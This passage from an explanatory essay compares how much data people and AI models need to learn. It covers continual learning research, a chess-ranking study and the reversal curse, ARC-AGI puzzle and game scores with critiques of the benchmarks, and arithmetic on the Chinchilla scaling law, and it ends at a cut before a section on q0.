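Continual backpropagation typically replaces fewer than one unit per update, but this kept the network learning through the long series of picture tasks. In a second test, the network had to recognise more and more kinds of object, up to 100. A network trained the ordinary way ended 5% less accurate than one retrained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed the deficit, although it replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. In a third test, a standard program learning to make a simulated ant walk improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million it was failing every time. With continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

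These experiments provide convincing evidence about the ability to learn, but little about forgetting. In the object test, the researchers kept training the network on the old objects so that forgetting would not affect the result. The networks were also tiny by current standards, because running such a study on large language models would have cost far too much. In some of the tests, a simple penalty on large weights did nearly as well.

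Richard Sutton, one of the paper's authors and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published results don't establish this. Replacing the least-used units might even make some forgetting worse, since the units behind a skill needed once a year would look unused for most of the year.

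Oak Lab bases its argument for continual learning on its "big world hypothesis", that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). If so, an agent has to keep learning for as long as it operates. The lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. Sutton says deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

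One of these ideas is a form of meta-learning. *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS conference abstract by Sutton, describes a system in which every weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves at each update. The system learns these step sizes as it goes. A weight whose recent adjustments all pointed the same way could take bigger steps, while one that holds settled knowledge could almost stop moving. This might protect old skills without freezing the whole network. The agent is also meant to keep inventing its own features and subtasks. This is more a research plan than a result, since Oak Lab was only starting out in mid-2026.

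Its most debatable commitment is to learn without storing or replaying data. This saves memory and energy, but it means the system can learn from each experience only once. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) tries to make up for this by giving the agent a second training goal, which is to build a better internal description of what it sees. This improved performance on several sets of simple video games. But the Princeton models trained on infants' recordings learned words poorly without their evening review, and brains seem to replay the day's events during sleep. A learner with little data probably has good reason to go over it more than once.

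### Changing the weights after release

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single problem. If a puzzle comes with four solved examples, the system hides one and trains a temporary copy of the model to predict it from the other three. It repeats this with each example and with rotated or recoloured versions, uses the adjusted copy to answer the real question, and then discards the copy. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used this method on the first generation of ARC puzzles. A model with eight billion parameters reached 53% on the public test set, and on some tasks the extra training multiplied accuracy by up to six. Because the original weights never change, the method causes no forgetting, but it also doesn't improve the model for the next puzzle. CLaaS is meant to produce lasting improvement by updating the model from feedback on its work after release, while rehearsing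 earlier experiences from the same deployment.

*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, proposes memory that works at several speeds. It treats in-context learning as a kind of associative memory, in which one item calls up another. It places the context, which changes with every token, and the pretrained weights, which hardly ever change, at two ends of a range. The design adds blocks of weights that update at rates in between, so that a useful pattern could pass from the fast blocks to the slower ones over time. Many neuroscientists think human memories move from temporary to long-term storage in a similar way. The researchers tested the idea on small models, and it still needs a test at the scale of a leading model.

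The most direct approach is to write new information into the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tried this with twenty facts, one after another, on the open Qwen3 models. It is easier for a model to recite a newly trained fact than to use it. A model that has learned that a certain bridge is closed, for example, may repeat the sentence perfectly and still plan a route across the bridge. Later facts also interfered with earlier ones. For some lost facts, however, the model still gave the right words a raised probability after it had stopped using them in its answers, so some of what looks like erasure may be a failure to retrieve. Twenty facts is also far fewer than a person learns in an ordinary week.

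*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on new subjects, on facts that had changed since training, and on long-running tasks. Compressing the context made models more efficient but hardly improved their ability to learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for changed facts, though unreliable reward signals easily disrupted it. A single method may therefore not be enough. A model might need only notes to remember a customer's address, but changes to its weights to learn a new trade.

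Even a reliable method of learning after release would change a model that had already been tested. Before customers depend on a model, people test its abilities, look for dangerous behaviour and check that other software works with it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is losing these assurances, because they apply only to the exact weights that were tested. It proposes confining the updates to a region in which the released file stays the same, with a proof that training cannot leave that region. Without something of this kind, a company whose model learned during use would have to keep repeating its safety checks or sell a model that nobody had tested in its current form.

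## Giving people and models the same new thing to learn

A researcher can give an educated adult and a pretrained model something new to both and count how many examples each needs to learn it. This is the fairest available test of data efficiency. Both learners keep whatever they start with, and the count begins at the first new example, so nobody has to decide how many tokens a childhood is worth or whether evolution counts as training. The test is also narrower, because it measures how quickly a trained model learns something new and ignores the data used to train it, so Ben could win it despite having worked through 20,000 calculus problems.

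A comparison between people and models means little unless both see the same examples, get the same feedback and answer the same test questions. The material must also be missing from the model's training data. This is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the web, so researchers invent the material or keep it secret. Ideally, people and models would also start with similar expectations, because a learner that already leans toward the right answer needs less evidence.

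### A made-up chess ranking

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, made up a ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. People and models both know of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy, but there are no established facts about which of them played better. The researchers randomly assigned the three presidents to first, third and fifth place. In one condition, Einstein was second and Presley fourth, so Einstein ranked above Presley, as most people would expect. In the other, the two swapped places.

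Learners judged statements about neighbouring names in the ranking as true or false, and then saw the right answer. They never saw the whole ranking. If the order was Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley, Roosevelt, a learner might see "Lincoln is better than Einstein" (true) and "Lincoln is worse than Einstein" (false). Each of the four neighbouring pairs had two such statements, making eight in all. The names in a pair always came in the same order.

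People went through the eight statements 20 times, with arithmetic in between to keep them from holding the answers in mind. Then they judged 40 statements without feedback. Eight were the ones they had practised, and another eight reversed those, as in "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". The other 24 compared figures who were not neighbours, such as Lincoln and Kennedy, so the learner had to combine two or more facts.

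The models were DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each model on the statements, using low-rank adaptation, and separately put five rounds of statements and answers into the prompt.

| Learner | Rounds needed to pass 90% on the practised statements | Test score, Einstein above Presley | Test score, Presley above Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90% | 86% |
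| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 79% | 73% |
| Models learning in context | 2 or fewer | above the fine-tuned models, below people | above the fine-tuned models, below people |

Ten rounds come to 80 questions and 35 rounds to 280, so the fine-tuned models needed 3.5 times as much data as people. That is far below the ratio of 100,000 or more for a lifetime's words. The exact figure doesn't mean much, because it depends on training settings that the researchers tuned only lightly. It also makes people look somewhat better than they were, because Han and McClelland analysed only the 54 people, out of 72, who got at least 80% right in the last four rounds, while every fine-tuning run reached 100%. Still, on this small task, most of the gap disappears when both learners start with prior knowledge.

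The in-context figure has a different problem. During the test, the models still had all the statements and answers in their context, while people had to remember theirs. This makes it unsurprising that the models learned the practised statements so fast, and more surprising that they still scored below people on the test.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The fine-tuned models got the practised statements right but scored at chance on the reversed ones. A model that reliably marked "Lincoln is better than Einstein" as true did no better than guessing on "Einstein is worse than Lincoln". Lukas Berglund and colleagues had described this failure in 2023 and named it the reversal curse.

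This makes more sense given what fine-tuning does. Each update makes the answer "true" or "false" more likely after one particular string of words. The reversed string never appears, so training never corrects the model's answer to it, and the change to the weights may not carry over. But when the original statement is in the prompt, the model can still use it while answering the question, and the attention layers can relate the two names in either order.

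The fine-tuned models learned more than eight sentences. They scored 79% and 73% on the test, whereas a learner that knew the practised statements and guessed at everything else would score 60%. They did best on comparisons between the top and bottom figures. Han and McClelland suspect that the ends of the ranking are easier to learn. The top figure wins every comparison it appears in, so a model could get those questions right by learning that Lincoln is good at chess, without learning the order.

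All three models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones might do better. But the 2026 experiment that trained twenty facts into Qwen3 models found a similar weakness, as those models could recite a new fact more easily than they could use it. Developers can also work around the problem by giving a model the facts in its context, having it write out the reversed statements and the conclusions that follow, and then fine-tuning it on those as well. This requires more computation but no more facts from outside. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that this kind of addition made fine-tuned models generalise better.

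### People who built a ranking

After the test, Han and McClelland asked people to write down the full ranking and say how much they had kept it in mind. Of the 54 people, 29 reported relying on a ranking while learning and 37 during the test, though nobody had told them to build one. These people scored about ten percentage points higher. They also took about as long on every question, as if reading the answer off a list. The others, who had memorised separate statements, slowed down when they had to reverse or combine them.

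The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B the ranking itself, as a single line in the form A > B > C > D > E. Its answers became almost perfect, and it wrote about the same amount of reasoning for every question. So the model could use a ranking when given one, but it hadn't made one on its own, even when the prompt asked it to reason before answering.

People rated their own strategies afterward, and those who build rankings may be more careful or better at reasoning, so their higher scores don't prove that ranking helped. The experiment with Llama is better evidence that ranking helps.

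The best models no longer seem to have this limitation when they learn in context. ARC Prize reports that when GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games in September 2026, it wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game state and planning moves. Han and McClelland saw the same kind of unprompted reorganising in people but not in the older models. The ARC Prize result is not evidence about fine-tuning, because playing the games did not change Astra's weights.

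### Varied and repeated examples

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave a ring puzzle to people and to small transformers. Both inferred the rule when trained on varied pictures and memorised when trained on repeated ones. In the full study, with 530 people, the researchers also tested cases where the two strategies give different answers, by showing a familiar picture with a different number in the position that the rule picks out. People and networks both tended to use whichever strategy their training had favoured.

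Only 4% of people and 7% of networks learned both strategies from data that was simply more or less repetitive. When half of the trials were varied and half were repetitive, 34% of people and 62% of networks learned both.

The order of the trials affected people and networks differently. The researchers gave two groups of 50 people the same trials, but one group saw the varied trials first and the other saw the repetitive ones first. People who began with varied trials were better at applying the rule to new pictures and remembered the familiar pictures just as well. Memorising first seems to have made the rule harder to discover. The networks gained nothing from either order. They learned the strategy that suited the first half of the trials, then lost it while learning the strategy for the second half, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

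The researchers had predicted the difference between the two groups on the rule test, which makes it more credible. The evidence was weak on a combined measure of learning both strategies, and one of the two statistical tests was inconclusive. The result does fit with findings from the BabyLM contest, where putting text in order by hand has not consistently helped models either.

In another experiment, the researchers studied how people found the answer by blurring the screen and having them move a small clear window around it with the mouse. People who had learned the rule searched for the matching picture first, then moved three steps clockwise to the number. The transformer's two attention heads carry out the same two operations, but the network links every picture to its number at once, while people link only the one they need.

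These networks had only two layers and, unlike the people, had no prior knowledge. So the study is good evidence about which strategy a mixture of examples encourages, but not about how much data each learner needs.

### The ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to give people and machines the same unfamiliar problems. The first two versions use puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle, with B for blue, R for red and a dot for an empty square.

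```
           Before       After

Example 1  . . . .      . . . .
           . B . .      . B . .
           . . . .      . B . .
           . . . .      . B . .

Example 2  . . . .      . . . .
           . R . .      . R R R
           . . . .      . . . .
           . . . .      . . . .

Example 3  . . B .      . . B .
           . . . .      . . B .
           R . . .      R R R R
           . . . .      . . B .

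Test       . . . B      ?
           . B . .
           R . . .
           . . . .
```

In the first example, a blue square extends downwards to the edge. In the second, a red square extends to the right. Those two examples don't settle what happens where the lines cross, but the third does, because the crossing square is red. In the test grid, the two blue squares therefore extend down to the bottom edge, and the red line crosses both. The rows of the answer are:

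```
. . . B
. B . B
R R R R
. B . B
```

A solver has only three examples, so it needs good priors, such as the assumptions that lines continue and that the same rule applies to every grid.

On average, people solve most of these puzzles but not all of them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that 1,729 people recruited online averaged 76% on the first version's training puzzles and 64% on a harder public set. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, dropped the puzzles that people can solve at a glance. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that ordinary people average 60% on this version. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, but that is a much weaker standard than one person solving them all.

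### The ARC games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions. The game doesn't name any objects or state a goal, so the player has to work these out by acting.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. They got the same instructions as the models and one attempt at each game. They were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize removed or revised any game that proved too hard, so the claim that people can solve 100% of the games partly reflects how it chose them. In the published data for 25 games, people finished the game in 145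 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 people who tried one of the hardest did.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level it is roughly

*(actions the typical person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²*

If a typical person needs 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. The Decoder explains that only actions that change the game count, so a model can use any amount of computation between moves without penalty. Actions are a sensible measure of data efficiency because each one gives the player a new observation.

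ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best person on each game, then switched to the median person on each level. It also began letting models earn up to 115% on a level, so that one bad level would not spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together, these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Scores up to December 2026

Machine scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to above the human average in little more than a year, and progress on the games was even faster. The scores from July onwards come from the ARC Prize scoreboard.

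| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | | 3% | |
| November 2025 | Winner of that year's contest | | 24% | |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | | | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
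| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Ten entries on the scoreboard have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that version can no longer separate the best models.

Smaller systems have improved too. The contest allows only programs that run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year, and that the winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The system Frieder describes scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. In that system, several copies of a language model each wrote and tested a program to transform the grids, and a further step checked and revised their answers.

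Scores on the games vary greatly with the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness, the provider adapter, also keeps and condenses the model's earlier reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

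ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

The tests are expensive to run. In September, ARC Prize spent about $19,000 on the run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. That run used at most 110 unpublished games, so it cost at least $170 a game. On the standard harness, more thinking made the runs cheaper because Astra needed fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,000 at maximum effort.

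### Objections to the ARC scores

Some critics argue the tests mostly measure vision. Early models often failed on very large grids, and the games require a player to make sense of a long series of images. Poor vision may explain some failures, but models improved enormously when researchers changed only the harness. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by letting it keep its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues used Schema, a harness that makes the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%.

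That result needs some discounting because Schema reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Schema also helps the model turn the raw grid into objects, so part of the gain may come from better perception. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently learn these games from little experience, without any change to its weights, if the surrounding software made good use of what it had seen.

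A more serious objection is that companies can train models on similar puzzles. They can't copy the unpublished ones, but they can generate millions in the same style. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), discusses contamination of the tests and a form of overfitting that depends on what a model already knows. The people in the studies had no practice at ARC puzzles, although many had presumably played video games.

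The benchmark scores give this objection some support. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A general ability to learn unfamiliar things should carry over better than that, though part of the difference could come from the harness. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, so a system can solve many of the puzzles without broad training.

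New versions of ARC-AGI have also been hard for models at first. An early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, but o3 later scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The leading models also did poorly on the games when they launched in March 2026. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which still scored below 1%. Six months after the launch, GPT-6 had practically solved the games. That may be because models became better learners, because companies trained them on similar games, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

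A model's first score on a new kind of test is more informative, because developers have had little chance to practise for it. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If the best models do well in the first week, that will be much stronger evidence of general learning than another 100% on the games.

A forum user, momom2, also criticizes the scoring, arguing in *momom2's Shortform* that ARC Prize chose a measure that guarantees people high scores and punishes anything that does worse. The criticism is partly right. Squaring the ratio makes a model that needs twice as many actions look four times worse, and a person who failed to finish more than half of the games would score far below 100%. But this bias works against the models, so it can't explain why the best of them now do so well. GPT-6 Astra's lead over the median person comes from a plain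 count of actions, so it doesn't depend on the squaring.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning give different answers

Whether models learn faster or more slowly than people depends on the kind of learning. When the best models learn in context, they now need less experience than a typical person to master an unfamiliar game. Models fine-tuned on the chess ranking needed more repetitions than people and could not reliably reverse the facts they had learned. The fine-tuning result is less certain because it comes from older models and one small task, but the game scores don't contradict it.

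Suppose a company gives a new employee and a leading model the same 300-page manual for an unfamiliar machine. By lunchtime the model can probably answer more questions about it. A month later the employee may be ahead, having remembered what they learned and noticed a few things the manual leaves out.

Patel's argument about hiring hundreds of experts for each skill is about learning by changing a model's weights. A high score on the ARC games isn't evidence against it, because it shows learning from context. Similarly, the reversal curse doesn't show that a model will be slow to learn a game from its context, because the curse concerns what a model learns through changes to its weights.

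## Whether larger models or more computation can replace data

Larger models learn more from each token than smaller ones. The brain has about 20 times as many synapses (the connections between its cells) as the leading models have parameters, so a brain-sized model might need much less data than today's models. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that no model, however large, could learn from as little data as a person needs. The argument relies on a formula that developers use to plan training runs, and it holds for models trained in the usual way. Researchers have cut the data a small model needs by a factor of about 13 by training it differently, but this took far more computation.

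### The Chinchilla formula

Developers want to know how good a model will be before they pay to train it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

*L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ*

- L is the model's loss on text it has not seen.
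- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure whether the pot will contain tea or coffee.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/Nᵃ is the extra loss that comes from having only that many.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss that comes from having only that much data.
- A, B, a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. The exponents a and b set how quickly the two extra losses shrink as the model and its training set grow.

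The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding b to two decimal places made the fit worse. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs.

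| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The formula is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the original team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97.

### Making the model infinitely large

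If Chinchilla had infinitely many parameters, the 0.081 of its loss that comes from its limited size would disappear. Its developers could then reduce the training data until the loss returned to 1.97. At that point the data term would have grown from 0.075 to about 0.157, or 2.08 times its old value. Because the data term is proportional to 1/Dᵇ, D would fall by a factor of 2.08^(1/0.366), which is about 7.4. The model would need 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

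The same steps work for any model. The factor by which data can fall is

*(1 + size term ÷ data term)^(1/b)*

It becomes even simpler for a compute-optimal model, one that gets the lowest possible loss from a fixed amount of computation. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so 1% more parameters costs the same as 1% more data. At the best split, the two must also help equally, or the developer could do better by moving some computation from one to the other. Adding 1% to N shrinks the size term by about a%, and adding 1% to D shrinks the data term by about b%. So a × size term = b × data term, the size term divided by the data term is b/a, and the factor is

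*(1 + b/a)^(1/b)*

With the original constants this is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or 8.5. With the corrected constants it is 7.1. Patel rounds it to about 10.

### Models trained on extra data

To keep running costs down, developers usually train smaller models on much more data than is compute-optimal. Such a model's size term is large compared with its data term, so replacing the model with an infinitely large one would save more data than replacing a compute-optimal model would.

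| Model | Tokens per parameter | Data saved, original constants | Data saved, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, 200 trillion tokens (Patel's guesses for a leading model) | 40 | 4-fold | 12-fold |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 214 | 12-fold | 33-fold |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 55-fold | 166-fold |

The results depend heavily on the constants. Using the original unrounded exponents raises the 12 in the second row to 15, and using the corrected constants nearly triples it.

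These savings are all far smaller than the gap between models and people, which is 50,000-fold or more by most counts. Patel assumes a person takes in 200 million words, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the table was trained on 75,000 times as many tokens. With a 33-fold saving, an infinitely large model would still need about 460 billion tokens, which is 2,300 times Patel's figure for a person.

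Starting from a smaller model can also make the factor arbitrarily large. A small model's loss can't fall below E plus its own size term, however much data it is trained on, and a big enough model can match that loss with a limited amount of data. A very large factor therefore mostly reflects inefficient use of data by the small model.

A model can't have infinitely many parameters, so a brain-sized model is a more realistic case. If the leading model in the first row grew from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters, it could reach the same loss with 6.4 times less data under the corrected constants, or 2.6 times less under the original ones. It would still need at least 30 trillion tokens.

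### How far to trust the formula

The models used to fit the formula had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. An infinitely large model and a learner with a person's supply of words both fall far outside those ranges. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a person has about 500,000 parameters for every word they hear.

The formula fits worst for the few results closest to this situation, where very large models were trained on little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of the models they recovered out of their main fit. These five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar amounts of computation. The five models did worse than the formula predicts, so they don't support the idea that size can make up for data.

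Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a more general problem. The Chinchilla formula adds the size term and the data term, so it assumes that the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. In two large sets of training runs, increasing size and data together lowered the loss more than the formula allows. Its errors were largest, at several per cent, where size and data were most out of balance. The researchers' own formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

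*L = (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ + E*

This reduced the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. Patel's argument relies on the two terms being independent, but the derivation still works without that assumption, because two models with the same loss must also have the same sum inside the brackets, whatever k is. The constants have to be fitted again, and the saving will be somewhat different, but it is still limited.

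Loss may also be a poor measure of what people are good at. In the guessing games that Shlegeris and colleagues ran, people never matched even a tiny model, so nobody can say how much less data a person would need to reach Chinchilla's loss. The formula's limit on how far size can replace data applies to models trained to predict text in the ordinary way and judged by their loss. A system that learned as people do might have a high loss and still be very good at learning a new trade.

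### The brain as a very large network

Large brains that learn from little data make evolutionary sense. A developer can buy more text, but an animal can only take in so much data before it has to find food and avoid predators. It can grow more synapses, though, if it eats enough to power them. A huge network and a small amount of data may therefore be the best combination available to it, even though this uses computation inefficiently.

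Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain range from 100 to 150 trillion, which is 20 to 30 times the number of parameters that Patel attributes to a leading model. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell, which suggests that one synapse may be equivalent to many parameters. But much of that detail may be irrelevant to thinking. Counting each synapse as more parameters also wouldn't save the argument that the brain's size explains its data efficiency, because Patel's calculation already allows for infinitely many parameters.

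The essayist Gwern Branwen agrees that ordinary training wouldn't make a brain-sized network learn like a person, and proposes a different kind of training in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Branwen observes that language models can memorise whole pages after one reading, while people forget most of their childhood and struggle to memorise even one page. Ordinary training takes a model to the nearest solution that works, which tends to be a collection of memorised facts and shortcuts. The resulting model does well on common questions and badly on unusual ones. On this view, people generalise better partly because they memorise less.

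The main evidence is a phenomenon called grokking. A small network trained on arithmetic problems first memorises them, so it gets all of its training problems right and nearly all new ones wrong. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes starts getting the new ones right too, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Training constantly pushes the weights to stay small, which favours the general method because it is simpler.

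Branwen proposes making this happen across language as a whole. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, but would train on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible so that memorising them would be of little use. The learning rate, or step size, would alternate between high phases, which would push the network out of solutions based on memorising, and low phases, which would let it settle into better ones. Branwen expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training and then improve at many things at once.

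Nobody has tried this at close to the proposed size. Branwen suggests first training small models this way on arithmetic and seeing whether they improve faster on the hardest 0.1% of problems. Another test would use small image classifiers, which usually make absurd mistakes when someone changes a picture in ways a person would hardly notice. If an unusual learning rate schedule alone made a small classifier resistant to these changes, that would be surprising evidence for the theory.

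A full-scale trial would be expensive but possible. Training a 100-trillion-parameter model on one pass over 200 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, so 50 passes would use roughly as much computation as training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Memory would be a bigger obstacle, because the weights alone would fill 200 terabytes.

There are also reasons to doubt that size is the main explanation for how little data people need. Branwen points out that children can lose half of their brain in surgery and still develop well, and that people with much smaller brains than average usually get by. If people learned efficiently because they have so many synapses, these losses should matter more. Byrnes considers the size explanation coherent but wrong, because brains keep learning throughout life and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of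 a transformer.

### Using unlimited computation on 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested part of this idea on small models in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (ICLR 2026). They asked how low the loss can go if a developer has only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation.

Using a bigger model and training it on the same text many times soon leads to overfitting, in which the model learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss the researchers could get this way was 3.75.

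They then increased the weight decay, a setting that makes every weight shrink slightly at each update unless the data keeps pushing it back up. This makes it costly for the model to keep a weight that helps with only one or two sentences. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models did better again, and their losses closely followed a simple formula, with N in billions of parameters:

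*L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43*

So the best possible loss for a single model of any size would be 3.43. Loss falls much faster with size here than in the Chinchilla formula, where the exponent is about a third as large, which means the benefit also runs out sooner. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the limit. If the curve holds for much larger models, growing to a trillion parameters would hardly lower the loss further. This result gives no sign of the sudden improvement that Branwen's theory predicts, but it doesn't refute the theory, because no smooth curve fitted to small models would show it.

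Training several models helped more than training one larger model. In an ensemble, each model starts from different random weights and is trained on the text in a different order, and their predictions are averaged. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each performed better than the limit for a single model of any size. One likely reason is that a passage often contains several clues to the next word. A single model tends to rely on whichever clue it learns first, and that clue differs between models, so an ensemble can use more of them.

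| Method | Lowest loss, with unlimited computation | Data saved |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and repeated text | 3.75 | |
| The same, with heavy weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| Ensembles of large models, with heavy weight decay | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

The 5.17-fold saving means the usual method would need about a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.17. Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 raises the probability given to the right token by about 80% on average. The last two losses in the table are estimates from fitted curves, but the best ensemble the researchers trained, with five 1.4-billion-parameter models, achieved a 3.75-fold data saving.

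Running many models would be expensive for customers, so Kim and colleagues tried to transfer an ensemble's knowledge to one model through distillation. Eight models generated text, and a new 300-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of that text and the original kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distilling a single model into another of the same size also produced a student clearly better than its teacher, although no outside information was added.

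The researchers repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that the proportional saving stays roughly constant as the amount of data increases. The improvements also carried over to tests of everyday physics and school science, where the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. But 1.6 billion tokens is about 1/20,000 of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on, so it is uncertain whether a leading model would benefit as much.

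### The Slowrun contest

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest on this question. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a BabyLM entry gets, and the lowest loss wins. Some tracks are for short training runs, and one has almost no limit on computing time.

The organisers convert a loss into a data saving by comparing it with a reference curve, which shows the loss a standard small model reaches with different amounts of text. For example, the standard model needs a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.046, so an entry that reaches it with 100 million uses 10 times less data. The last column in this table shows the savings calculated from the same curve for several records from the unlimited track and for the best later result.

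| Date in 2026 | Method | Loss | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters and heavy weight decay | 3.402 | 3.9-fold |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 | 5.2-fold |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before it | 3.126 | 8-fold |
| 19 March | Models reuse some of their layers several times | 3.045 | 10-fold |
| 23 April | More models, with several changes to their design | 3.001 | 12-fold |
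| June | q0, described below | 2.987 | 12.9-fold |

The March entry that reached 10-fold data efficiency used 1.8-billion-parameter models totaling 18 billion parameters, according to Q Labs. The gains came quickly but required much more computation. The first entry took 47 minutes on eight chips, while the April record took 68 hours on 32 chips, about 350 times as much chip time for three times the data saving.

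### How q0 works

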